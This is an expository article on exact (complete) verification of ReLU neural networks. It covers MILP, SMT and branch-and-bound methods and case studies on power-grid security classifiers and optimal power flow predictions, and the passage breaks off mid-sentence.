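# Exact verification of neural networks outside aviation: power grids, vehicles, robots, medicine and computer networks

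## What a complete verifier proves and how to judge its use

Neural network verification means proving how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set, including the infinitely many that testing leaves untried. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the first translation of a network into logical constraints to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, before the current wave of deep learning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) first showed the method working at a useful size, on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

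Testing can miss many of the failures that a complete verifier finds. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured the share of handwritten-digit test images that a network gets wrong when an adversary may shift every pixel by a bounded amount. For one network, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and shifts of up to 0.4, a strong automated attack caused errors on 39.2% of the images. Their verifier determined for every image whether an error was possible and found that the true share was 49.0%, so the attack had missed about a fifth of the failures.

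### Networks, properties and verdicts

Most exact verification concerns ReLU networks. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is active when it passes its number on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network computes a linear function of its input. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is linear within each one.

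A property is a statement that for every input in a given region, the network's output meets a given condition. In local robustness, for example, the region contains all slightly changed versions of one input, and the condition is that the network's decision stays the same. Someone has to write the region and the condition as inequalities. "The car brakes for pedestrians" is not yet a property, because nobody has a set of inequalities that describes exactly the camera images with a pedestrian in them.

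A query puts one property to one network, and there are three possible verdicts:

- proved: no input in the region breaks the condition;
- counterexample found: the program returns a concrete input that breaks it, which anyone can then feed to the network;
- timeout: the program has reached its time limit and the question stays open.

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Using one is also called "exact verification". An incomplete verifier also gives valid proofs, but it may fail to reach an answer no matter how long it runs. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the two are hard to tell apart under a time limit, because both leave some queries unanswered. A longer limit, however, lets a complete verifier answer more of them.

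### A worked example

Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

The region is every x from 0 to 2, and the property is that y lies between 0 and 1.

The proof method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one step at a time. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. The second ReLU receives x − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1] and twice its output lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting gives y a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid but too loose to prove that y stays in [0, 1]. The lower bound, for example, combines the first ReLU's value at x = 0 with the second ReLU's value at x = 2, and no single input produces both. An incomplete verifier that uses only interval arithmetic therefore returns no answer.

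A complete verifier continues by splitting the region into cases. The first ReLU never receives a negative number in this region, so its state is decided. The second is undecided because it changes state at x = 1, so the verifier checks each side of that point separately. For x from 0 to 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, which leaves y = x. For x from 1 to 2, it outputs x − 1, which leaves y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. In both cases y stays within [0, 1], and the two cases cover the whole region, so this proves the property. If the condition had been y ≤ 0.9, the same split would have led to the counterexample x = 1, where y = 1.

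Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The program computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they settle the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU, creates one case with the unit active and another with it inactive, and computes new bounds for each. It discards every case that the bounds settle and splits the rest again, testing concrete inputs along the way to look for a counterexample. The procedure must end because the network has finitely many ReLUs. Once the program splits all the undecided ones, each remaining case is a linear problem that standard methods solve exactly.

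The example makes splitting look a little better than it is, because interval arithmetic is about the crudest bound there is. A common refinement encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle formed by its bent graph and the straight line joining the graph's end points. In the example, the line gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2 and hence y ≥ 0. The two arms of the graph give y ≤ x and y ≤ 2 − x, so y never exceeds 1. The triangle therefore proves the property without a split. In larger networks, the slack from many triangles adds up. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact answers with the incomplete verifiers of their day and found that, even on small networks, the best safety margin those verifiers could prove around a digit image was less than half the true one.

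### Three routes to the same verdict

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU receives z and outputs h, and z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable a for the state of the unit and replace h = max(z, 0) with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

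If a = 0, the constraint h ≤ u·a forces h to zero, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. The encoding is therefore exact. A general-purpose solver can then search for the worst output in the region. If that output meets the condition, the condition holds throughout the region; if not, the input that produced it is a counterexample. A decided ReLU needs no binary variable, so the worked example needs only one.

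As long as the bounds l and u are valid, their values affect speed, sometimes greatly, but not correctness. *SART* (2026), a proposal for reducing the number of binary variables, states the standard encoding with a single constant M, the larger of |l| and |u|, in place of both bounds. When Tjeng and colleagues made that substitution in their verifier, the mean time per image on a network with 4,804 ReLUs rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds on a machine with eight 2.2 GHz CPUs.

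An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together. Marabou, the SMT-based tool described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), takes the network and the negation of the property as constraints. Values that satisfy all of them are a counterexample, and a contradiction in every case proves the property. Marabou tightens bounds, searches for values that violate the ReLU constraints as little as possible, and splits on the ReLU that contributes most to the violation. It is complete for piecewise-linear networks. The other leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs) and is also complete for ReLU networks. It took first place in this year's VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition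 (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below, and adjusts the slope α of the lower line to tighten the result. In the worked example, slopes of 0 and 1 both give only y ≤ 2, while a slope of ½ gives y ≤ 1. Ordinary bound propagation ignores the conditions that earlier splits imposed. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes them through a second set of adjustable numbers, β, which avoids solving a slow linear program for every case.

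Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, is itself a form of branch and bound. The practical difference between the two approaches is the hardware. A GPU can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass, but its memory limits network size, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

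### Why solving time varies

Each undecided ReLU has two possible states, so n of them allow 2^n combinations, a 91-digit number when n is 300. Each additional undecided ReLU can double the work. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to avoid such growth on every network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed under a standard assumption that the problem stays hard when small random noise is added to every weight, even with a single hidden layer. The hard cases therefore do not depend on rare coincidences among the weights. The theorem covers the worst case, however, and does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

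In practice many units are decided. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before tighter bounds fixed the rest. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on digit classifiers with pixel shifts of up to 0.1, using eight 2.2 GHz CPUs, 8 GB of memory and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. In their results below, "certified" training minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case error, and "adversarial" training uses images altered to fool the network.

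| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs, mean | Labels ruled out early, mean | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

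The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but verifying one took almost forty times as long as verifying the other, and about 3% of the slower network's images were still undecided at the time limit. The network with 500 ReLUs also took longer to verify than the one with 48,064. Total size is therefore a poor predictor of solving time, and so is the solving time of another network that was trained differently.

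In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) varied the permitted input change on a fixed network and found that the difficulty of verification depended on it as well as on network size. Permitting a larger change widens the region to be checked, which leaves more units undecided.

The number of inputs also matters. With one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes state at no more than one point, so n ReLUs cut the line into at most n + 1 pieces and most of the 2^n combinations never occur. With d inputs, the number of pieces can grow roughly as n^d. For a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, that is 10,000 with two inputs and 10^20 with ten. Extra layers multiply the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a common assumption about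 computation, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case than going through all the pieces. When there are few inputs, a verifier can also split on the inputs themselves. Marabou, when it divides a query among several processors, does this by default only if there are ten inputs or fewer. Images have too many inputs for this to be practical, so verifiers such as the one in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) split on neurons.

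Finally, the form of the property affects how much work the verifier must do. For a single inequality, it has to check one worst case. For robustness of a classifier of the ten digits, it has to show that the correct label beats nine others, and it does less work for each label that early bounds rule out. Monotonicity means that raising a given input never lowers (or never raises) the output. Checking it requires comparing two inputs, which usually takes two copies of the network in one query and up to twice as many undecided ReLUs.

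### What a proof covers

All the properties so far are open-loop, meaning they concern one pass through the network, without the system it controls. For a robot's controller, one open-loop property is that the network does not output "forward" if the sensors show an obstacle close ahead. That the robot reaches the door from any starting point in a corridor without touching a wall is a closed-loop property, because each action changes what the robot senses next. An open-loop proof does not establish the closed-loop property, since a robot that never drives into an obstacle may still circle forever.

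Closed-loop verification is harder because the verifier has to chain together a copy of the network and a model of the motion for every time step, which multiplies the undecided ReLUs, and because equations of motion are rarely piecewise linear. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) enclose the motion between linear bounds and refine these by branch and bound, but they still call scalability the central obstacle. A closed-loop proof holds only for the modelled system and time span, so it no longer applies if the real robot's wheels slip more than the model allows.

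Even an open-loop proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites work showing that a network proved robust over the real numbers may not be robust in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can also affect the verifier's calculations. Marabou can produce a proof certificate for a separate checker, which guards against mistakes in the solver but not against rounding in the deployed network.

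### Judging a reported use

To judge any reported use of a complete verifier, we can ask which property it checked, how long the check took, and whether the result changed what people built, chose or released.

A statement of the proved property should give the input region as well as the condition, because a proof for the regions around a hundred test inputs does not apply to inputs outside them. A solving time means little without the size of the network, the hardware and the number of timeouts. An average that leaves out the timeouts makes a tool look faster than it is.

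Recorded influence, meaning what a source says the verdicts changed, falls into four grades:

- None reported. The source gives verdicts and mentions no effect on a decision.
- Retraining or redesign. Developers changed the network, its training data or the system around it in response. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, a power-systems paper that shares only its title with the work on feedback systems, used verification to select new training data for a network that predicts the stability of a planned North Sea wind power hub.
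- Choice of the network to run. Developers had several trained candidates and used the verdicts to pick among them.
- A decision to release or approve. A company, an operator or a regulator relied on the verdicts when it let a system into use or kept it out.

The grades are based on the written record, which may be incomplete. A company can act on a counterexample without publishing that it did, so "none reported" does not mean that nobody acted on the result. A high grade is also no evidence that the property was the right one to check.

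## Power grids: classifying operating points as secure or insecure

A transmission grid operator has to know whether the grid would survive a fault. Security assessment checks this for one operating point at a time, meaning one combination of generator outputs, loads and voltage settings. If the point is insecure, the operator changes it before a fault happens, for example by moving production from one power station to another.

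The usual criterion is N-1 security, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. Engineers check this by calculating the power flows in the intact grid and after each possible outage. Every line, generator and voltage must stay within its limits in each case. In the preventive form of the criterion, the generators keep their settings after an outage, except one, which makes up the difference between production and consumption.

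Small-signal stability is a separate requirement that oscillations in the grid die out after a small disturbance. To check it, engineers linearise the equations of the generators and their controls around the operating point and compute the eigenvalues σ + jω of the resulting matrix. Each oscillating mode swings at a rate ω and grows or decays at a rate σ, so the grid is stable if every σ is negative. An operator that wants both properties has to repeat the eigenvalue calculation for every outage.

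Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, timed the full set of security calculations on a standard test grid with 14 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. The calculations took an average of 0.22 seconds per operating point, while a neural network trained to predict the answer took 0.00007 seconds. For a thousand points, the calculations would take nearly four minutes and the network less than a tenth of a second.

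*Machine Learning in Power Systems* (Chatzivasileiadis, Venzke and colleagues, 2022), a magazine article for power engineers, describes how an operator might use this speed. The neural network would screen thousands of scenarios and pick out the few critical ones, which the operator would then study with conventional tools. The danger is that the network passes a critical scenario as secure, because nobody would check it again. A test accuracy of 99% gives little assurance against this if the test set lacks the critical cases.

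### From a trained classifier to a certified region

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied classifiers with two outputs, y₁ for "secure" and y₂ for "insecure". The larger output decides the label, and a tie counts as insecure. They scaled every input to between 0 and 1, wrote the trained network as a MILP with one binary variable for each ReLU, and passed it to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. The method is a complete verifier because they let Gurobi run until it had proved its answer optimal.

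Take an operating point r that the network labels secure. To check a region of fixed size around it, the optimiser solves

minimise y₁ − y₂, subject to |xᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

If the minimum is above zero, the network labels every point in the region secure. To find the largest such region, the authors make ε itself the quantity to minimise:

minimise ε, subject to |xᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i, and y₂ ≥ y₁.

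The solution is the point nearest r where the label changes, so every closer point provably has the same label as r. The region is a box in which all inputs can change at once, each by up to ε of its range. In the smallest test grid, an ε of 10% lets wind power change by up to 30 MW and load by up to 20 MW in either direction.

The same method finds misclassified points. For each sample in a data set, the optimiser searches for an operating point within a fixed ε of the sample that the network labels differently, and returns one if it exists. The authors then run the conventional assessment on that point. Sometimes the assessment confirms that the grid becomes insecure there, which means that the sample lies near the true security boundary and the network is right to change its label. If the assessment disagrees with the network, the network has misclassified the point, and the authors call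 it an adversarial example. Their counts are minimums because they check only the one point returned for each sample, and there may be other errors within the same ε.

The generator that balances the grid is not an input to the neural network, because the other quantities determine its output. Without a further constraint, the optimiser will therefore return input combinations that no grid could run at, such as nearly full wind power with all other generation and all load at zero. A single linear constraint that keeps the balancing generator within its limits excludes these combinations.

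### Four test cases

The paper covers four cases on three standard test grids. Two use the DC approximation, which ignores losses and voltage variation and makes the grid equations linear. The other two use the full AC equations. All runs used a laptop with a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and 32 GB of memory. "Sparse" networks have 80% of their weights set to zero.

| Test grid and criterion | Inputs | ReLUs | Test accuracy | Time to compute a region |
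|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, N-1 (DC) | 4 | 150 | 98.3% dense, 97.8% sparse | 473 s dense, 2.1 s sparse (secure region at zero load) |
| 162-bus, N-1 (DC) | 17 | 400 | 99.3% dense, 99.4% sparse | no answer in 50 min dense, 22 s sparse |
| 14-bus, N-1 (AC) and small-signal stability | 4 | 150 | 99.8% sparse | not reported |
| 162-bus, N-1 (AC), uncertain wind and load | 29 | 300 | 90.5% sparse | not reported |

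The 9-bus classifier takes the output of two generators, one wind farm and one variable load, and predicts whether the grid would survive the loss of any of six lines. With wind and load fixed, computing a region took an average of 5.5 seconds for the dense network and 0.3 seconds for the sparse one. The table shows the times for the region around the point of lowest generation and load, with all four inputs free. Tighter starting bounds from interval arithmetic usually reduced the computing time, but for that region they raised the dense network's time from 473 to 818 seconds.

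Repeatedly deleting the smallest weights and retraining made the networks sparse. On the 9-bus grid, this lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and made the slowest query between 150 and 500 times faster. On the 162-bus grid, verification gave an answer only for the sparse network. A proof about the sparse network does not apply to the dense one, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to run the sparse network.

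A region like this covers little of the input space. For the sparse 9-bus network, the certified secure box reaches 32.7% of the way along the range of each of the four inputs, so it fills about 1% of the volume (0.327⁴). The corresponding box on the 162-bus grid, which starts from zero generation and is labelled "insecure", reaches 65.2% of the way along each of 17 inputs and fills less than a thousandth of the volume. Certifying a useful share of the space would take a great many boxes, and the authors do not attempt it.

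They do report that, for the 14-bus network and the DC version of the 162-bus network, more than 99% of test samples keep their correct label under every change of up to 1% of each input's range. The 14-bus result is less impressive than it looks, because only 15 of the 1,500 test samples were secure and always answering "insecure" would have been right 99% of the time. The neural network correctly classified 12 of the 15 and labelled no insecure point as secure. The verifier found a misclassified point within 0.5% of one secure sample and two more a little further from other secure samples. All three were false alarms, meaning secure points that the neural network labelled insecure.

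The AC version of the 162-bus case had the worst results. The network wrongly labelled 609 of 13,944 insecure test samples as secure. Overall, it misclassified 9.5% of samples. For another 4.2%, the verifier found that an input change of up to 0.1% could cause an error. With changes of up to 1%, this rose to 31.6%, leaving at most 59% of samples robust. This case is the closest of the four to what a control room would need, since it includes full AC equations, adjustable voltages and uncertain wind and load. The authors suggest denser sampling or retraining but do not report trying either on this network.

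They ran the verifier over the 9-bus network's 8,500 training samples and found 1,152 misclassified points, then added these to the training set with the correct labels and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test samples with a nearby error fell from 1.3% to 0.7% for changes of up to 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% for changes of up to 10%. The recorded influence for this case is therefore retraining, although the grid is a textbook example that nobody operates. For the other three cases, it is "none reported".

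It is less clear that the verifier caused the improvement. The new points lay near the security boundary, where any extra data would probably have helped, and the authors did not try adding the same number of points by a method that needs less computation.

### A secure label is not a secure grid

A certificate of this kind proves only that the classifier outputs "secure" everywhere in a box. The operator wants to know that the grid is secure everywhere in the box, which follows only if the classifier is right at every point in it. Apart from the constraint on the balancing generator, the MILP contains nothing about the grid, so a network that labelled every operating point secure would have the largest certificates.

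Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis compare the network's labels with the grid's true security wherever they can. Under the DC approximation, they can find the nearest secure point to a given insecure one exactly by solving a convex optimisation problem. This gives the true size of the insecure region, which they compare with the size implied by the network's labels. Their formulation can't be used to prove the true size of a secure region, so they estimate it from a very large number of samples. Under the AC equations, they check individual points instead.

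The comparisons show that the sparse networks classify some insecure operating points as secure. On the 162-bus grid, no secure operating point exists within 66.2% of zero generation, yet the region that the sparse network classifies as insecure ends at 65.2%. On the 9-bus grid, the verifier certified that the sparse network classifies every point within 32.7% of the lowest operating point as secure, but sampling put the true secure region at 31.7%. Sampling can only overestimate this region, because it may miss the nearest insecure point. The certified box therefore contains insecure operating points, although the certificate is still valid because it covers only the network's classifications.

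A network can also be too cautious. The 9-bus grid can take up to 277.5 MW from the wind farm and remain secure. The dense network classifies no operating point above about 271 MW as secure, and the sparse one none above 267 MW, so an operator who relied on either would give up some wind power unnecessarily.

All these gaps are small, and an engineer might well accept them with a safety margin. But finding them took a separate calculation on the grid model, and the paper has no equivalent for AC grids that covers a whole region. Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues argue that operators can start to trust a network once they can anticipate its output for every point in the certified regions. That makes the network predictable but not necessarily correct, and correctness is what matters for security assessment.

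### The North Sea Wind Power Hub

The next case study, by Stiasny and colleagues (2022), applied the method to the proposed North Sea Wind Power Hub, which would collect offshore wind power at a central point at sea and send it to several countries. Power Technology lists the grid operators TenneT and Energinet among the hub's developers. The case study was based on one possible configuration, which Misyris, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2020) set out in *North Sea Wind Power Hub*.

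Their model has five wind farms, a machine that supports the voltage, and two converters that send direct current to shore. It takes 164 differential equations to describe. The neural network has only four inputs: the active and reactive power settings of the turbines, and two control parameters that determine how strongly the hub reacts to changes in frequency and voltage. Its output is a number rather than a label, namely the lowest damping ratio of any oscillation after the loss of any one turbine. The damping ratio of a mode is

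ζ = −100 σ / √(σ² + ω²),

in percent. The study requires at least 3%, at which each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before.

The verifier checked where this prediction crosses the threshold. The four inputs span a four-dimensional box with 16 corners. Starting from each corner, the MILP finds the largest region in which the predicted damping stays on the same side of 3%, with a margin. The procedure skips corners that are already too close to the threshold.

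The verdicts then steer the collection of data:

1. Train the network part of the way and compute the certified regions.
2. Draw a large number of random operating points, for example a million, and discard those inside a certified region.
3. Pick 200 of the remaining points, run the full physical simulation on them, and add the results to the training set.
4. Carry on training.

Simulations take a lot of computation, so the procedure aims to run them where the outcome is in doubt. But the certificates in the first step describe a half-trained network, which may be wrong about a whole region. If the network wrongly predicts stability throughout a box, the procedure will certify the box and never sample there, so the error can persist.

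Stiasny and colleagues compared this with two other ways of choosing about 200 extra points. One uses no verifier and picks random points that the half-trained network predicts are near the threshold. The other, the "directed walk", starts from simulated points and follows the gradient of the physical model towards the threshold. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over 100 training runs, for operating points with a true damping ratio between 2.75% and 3.25%, where mistakes matter most. The columns correspond to three ways of drawing the 625 initial points.

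| Extra training points | Regular grid | Latin hypercube | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 2.27 | 1.94 |
| Chosen with the verifier | 1.47 | 2.34 | 1.56 |
| Chosen by the network's predictions | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Directed walks | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.86 |

The verifier-based method came last of the three every time, and with the Latin hypercube, a scheme that spreads samples evenly over each input, it was no better than adding no points. It did poorly because the certified regions excluded only 40 to 50% of the input space. Of the points it added to the regular grid, 1.2% lay close to the threshold, barely more than the 1.1% in the original data. For directed walks the share was 77%. The 9-bus experiment lacked this comparison, although the two experiments are not quite alike. The 9-bus experiment added actual counterexamples, whereas the hub experiment used the proofs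 to rule regions out.

Stiasny and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They consider the approach without the verifier more promising for choosing data, and value exact verification for finding counterexamples and certifying regions. In one experiment that supports this view, they estimated the size of a certified region by random sampling and compared the estimate with the exact answer. The estimate became good after about 1,100 points in one run, but only after several hundred thousand in another, and an engineer could not have told from the samples which run was which.

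The networks selected for the verifier-based method were small, with three layers of 16 or 32 units. The computations ran on cluster nodes with two 12-core Intel Xeon processors at 2.2 GHz and 256 GB of memory. The paper gives no solving times and says only that verification quickly becomes the most computationally demanding step when the network is large.

No influence on the hub's planners has been reported. The study shows how a planner could use a certified region, for instance to find control settings that the network predicts to be stable at a given power output, but it presents these uses as illustrations. The planners have also had little to decide. Denmark's energy island in the North Sea, a related project, is on hold until 2036 at the earliest, according to DK Havenergi's *Five years after prestige project* (2026).

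### Have grid operators used it?

In their 2022 article, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues predicted that neural networks would enter safety-critical applications such as security assessment once an operator had the performance certificates and was satisfied with the network's performance. More than four years later, no grid operator is known to have run a pilot that used exact verification, either for security classifiers or for networks that predict generator settings, which the next section covers.

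Samuel Chevalier, a co-author of the hub study who now works at the University of Vermont, wrote in a grant proposal, *Performance Verification of Machine Learning Models*, that to his knowledge the power industry had not yet used any verification approach. He would have had good reason to mention a counterexample. The proposal is undated but refers to the Biden administration's executive order on AI as recent. It lists letters of collaboration from the regional operator ISO New England, the Vermont transmission company VELCO and the Vermont Electric Co-op. The three organizations promise to give feedback on the research but do not commit to using it.

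The European projects look similar. The Technical University of Denmark, where both the 2019 and the 2022 work originated, runs the VeriPhIED project to make neural networks for power systems verifiable. Its report on CORDIS (the European Commission's database of research results) for the period to April 2025, *Verified physics-aware machine learning to transform non-linear power system stability and optimization*, describes a version of alpha-beta-CROWN adapted to power system problems. The project worked with the wind developer Ørsted on faster simulation of wind farms, not on verification. A sister project's CORDIS report, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, describes faster verification of networks for grid optimisation, also as a research result.

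The closest thing to operator involvement is AI-EFFECT, an EU-funded network of laboratories for testing AI before it reaches the grid, which Dognini describes in *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition*. The Danish laboratory is to include verification among its methods. The Dutch one, which works with TenneT on congestion management, is to offer a verification package with guidelines for using synthetic grid data. Dognini reports plans rather than results and does not mention complete verifiers at either laboratory.

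The prediction has not come true so far, partly because operators are slow to use neural networks for critical tasks at all. According to the University of Vermont, the power sector mostly confines AI to specialised jobs such as forecasting demand. Chevalier considers the hesitation reasonable, since an operator's main goal is to keep the power on and a new tool that might improve performance could also cause an outage.

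The other part is technical. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that MILP gives exact guarantees but scales poorly, and newer work has largely moved to the bound propagation that alpha-beta-CROWN uses. Even so, Chevalier's proposal puts the limit of published work on power grids at about 1,000 buses, and he points out that the leading verifiers cannot enforce the physics of the grid as a constraint. He plans to put the neural network and the grid equations into one query, so that a proof would cover the resulting voltages and line flows as well as the network's output. For a security classifier, such a proof would show that the operating points it labels secure are actually secure.

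The 2022 prediction was conditional on operators having certificates that satisfied them, so it would be too harsh to call it wrong. The certificates in the 2019 and 2022 studies concern standard test grids and a detailed model of a proposed hub. An operator who received one today would still have to check whether the neural network's classification was correct inside the certified region. Under the AC equations, that check would require the same slow simulations that the network was meant to replace.

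## Power grids: bounding the errors of predicted generator settings

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand throughout a grid without exceeding any physical limit. Grid operators solve it to plan and run the grid, and electricity markets depend on it. As supply and demand become less certain, operators have to solve it more often and for more scenarios, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the solution directly from the demand.

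In its simplest form, the problem is to

minimise c·p, subject to

- generation minus demand equals the net outflow at every bus,
- the flow on every line stays within its limits,
- every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output,

where p lists the generators' outputs and c their costs per megawatt. Under the DC approximation, which two of the security classifiers also used, line flows depend linearly on the voltage angles, so the whole problem is a linear program. The AC version includes voltage magnitudes and reactive power, and its flows depend on products of voltages. This makes it non-convex, so a solver can settle on a solution that is cheapest only among its neighbours.

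Errors in predicted generator settings vary in size, unlike those of a security classifier, which is either right or wrong about an operating point. The verifier must therefore find the largest possible error. Under the DC approximation, it can also compare the prediction with the correct answer, because the correct answer can be expressed in the same set of linear constraints as the network.

### Three worst-case quantities

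Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to predict DC solutions for seven standard test grids. Each network takes the demand at every load and predicts the output of every generator except the balancing one. It has three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, with 80% of the weights set to zero. Each load can vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Over this whole region, the authors computed

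- the largest amount by which the predicted settings break a generator limit or a line limit,
- the largest distance between a predicted setting and the optimal one, as a share of the generator's range,
- the largest excess cost over the optimum, as a share of the cost at full load.

For limit violations, the MILP needs only the neural network and the linear formula for the line flows. Distance and excess cost depend on the optimum, which changes with the demand, so the MILP must also represent the inner optimisation, which it does through the optimality conditions. In a linear program, a solution that respects all limits is optimal exactly when there is a matching set of prices, one for each constraint, and every limit is either reached or has a price of zero. Each of these either-or conditions takes one binary variable. With a lower and an upper limit on every line and generator, these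 conditions add 24 binary variables on the 9-bus grid and 410 on the 118-bus grid, compared with at most 150 for the neural network.

Gurobi ran on a laptop with a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and 32 GB of memory. Tightening the bounds on the ReLUs took an average of 3.4 minutes, and finding the worst violations of generator and line limits took another 1.4 minutes. The distance and excess cost calculations together took an average of 0.3 minutes on the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid. On the two largest grids, Gurobi did not finish within three hours.

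In the table, the first number in each cell is the largest error among all 100,000 training and test samples, and the second is the worst case that the MILP found. All values are averages over five trained networks.

| Buses | Loads | Generator limit, MW over | Line limit, MW over | Distance from optimum | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 1.8 / 1.9 | 1.2% / 1.4% | 3.3% / 3.8% |
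| 30 | 21 | 1.7 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 3.1 | 2.0% / 6.4% | 0.6% / 2.5% |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 / 270.6 | 37.2 / 120.0 | 6.2% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 3.1% |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 / 23.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.5% / 18.6% | 0.2% / 1.8% |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 / 997.8 | 15.6 / 510.8 | 35.0% / 265.7% | 0.2% / 1.6% |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 / 1,563.3 | 180.0 / 974.1 | unsolved | unsolved |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 692.7 / 3,449.3 | unsolved | unsolved |

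The worst violation was on average 6.7 times the largest sampled one. The reported figure of 255 times compares the worst case with the average error on the test set. On the 118-bus grid, the predicted settings can exceed a generator limit by 998 MW, or 23.5% of the grid's maximum load. About half of the worst generator violations fell on the balancing generator, which absorbs the prediction errors of all the others. The low excess costs don't show on their own that the predicted settings are acceptable, because settings that break a limit can cost less than the true optimum.

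### Why sampling understates the worst case

Suppose that the settings a network predicts exceed a generator's limit by

100 · ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 1)) megawatts,

where each x is one of d loads, scaled from 0 at its lowest to 1 at its highest. The violation peaks at 100 MW when every load is at its highest. With three loads, it exceeds 90 MW in one six-thousandth of the region. About 17 of 100,000 random samples would land there, so sampling gives nearly the right answer. With ten loads, only one part in 3.6 million of the region has any violation at all, and 100,000 random samples would miss it completely with a probability of 97%. A MILP solver has a single ReLU to deal with in both cases and returns 100 MW.

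The test grids follow the same pattern. On the 9-bus grid, which has three loads, the computed worst cases are at most 1.2 times the sampled ones, but on the grids with 99 loads or more, they are 5 to 33 times as large. The worst cases also lie on the boundary of the region, as in the example. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range of each load from 60–100% to 68–92%, every worst case on the three grids they tried fell below a fifth of its original value.

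They therefore recommend training a network on a wider region than the one where it will be used. Widening the region is easier at the lower end than at the upper end, because the DC problem often has no solution when loads exceed 100%. They tested this only by narrowing the region for networks they already had, so the recorded influence is "none reported".

A shortcut weakens the claim that these worst cases are exact. To save binary variables, the paper fixes the state of every ReLU that was always active or always inactive in the 100,000 samples, on average 56.5% of the ReLUs. Fixing a ReLU in the MILP excludes every input that would switch it. Such inputs may well exist near the boundary, where samples are rare and the worst cases lie. The violations that Gurobi found are real, so sampling does understate the worst case. But the figures are guaranteed upper limits only if none of the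 fixed ReLUs ever switches, and the paper reports no check of this. The proof that no line on the 57-bus grid can be overloaded depends on the same assumption.

### Checking many limits in one query

Larger networks need a faster verifier than Gurobi. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, adapted such problems to alpha-beta-CROWN. An operator wants to know whether any limit can break, which could mean hundreds of separate queries. The authors reduce them to one. For each limit they compute the margin, meaning the limit minus the predicted value, and then look for the smallest margin. Since

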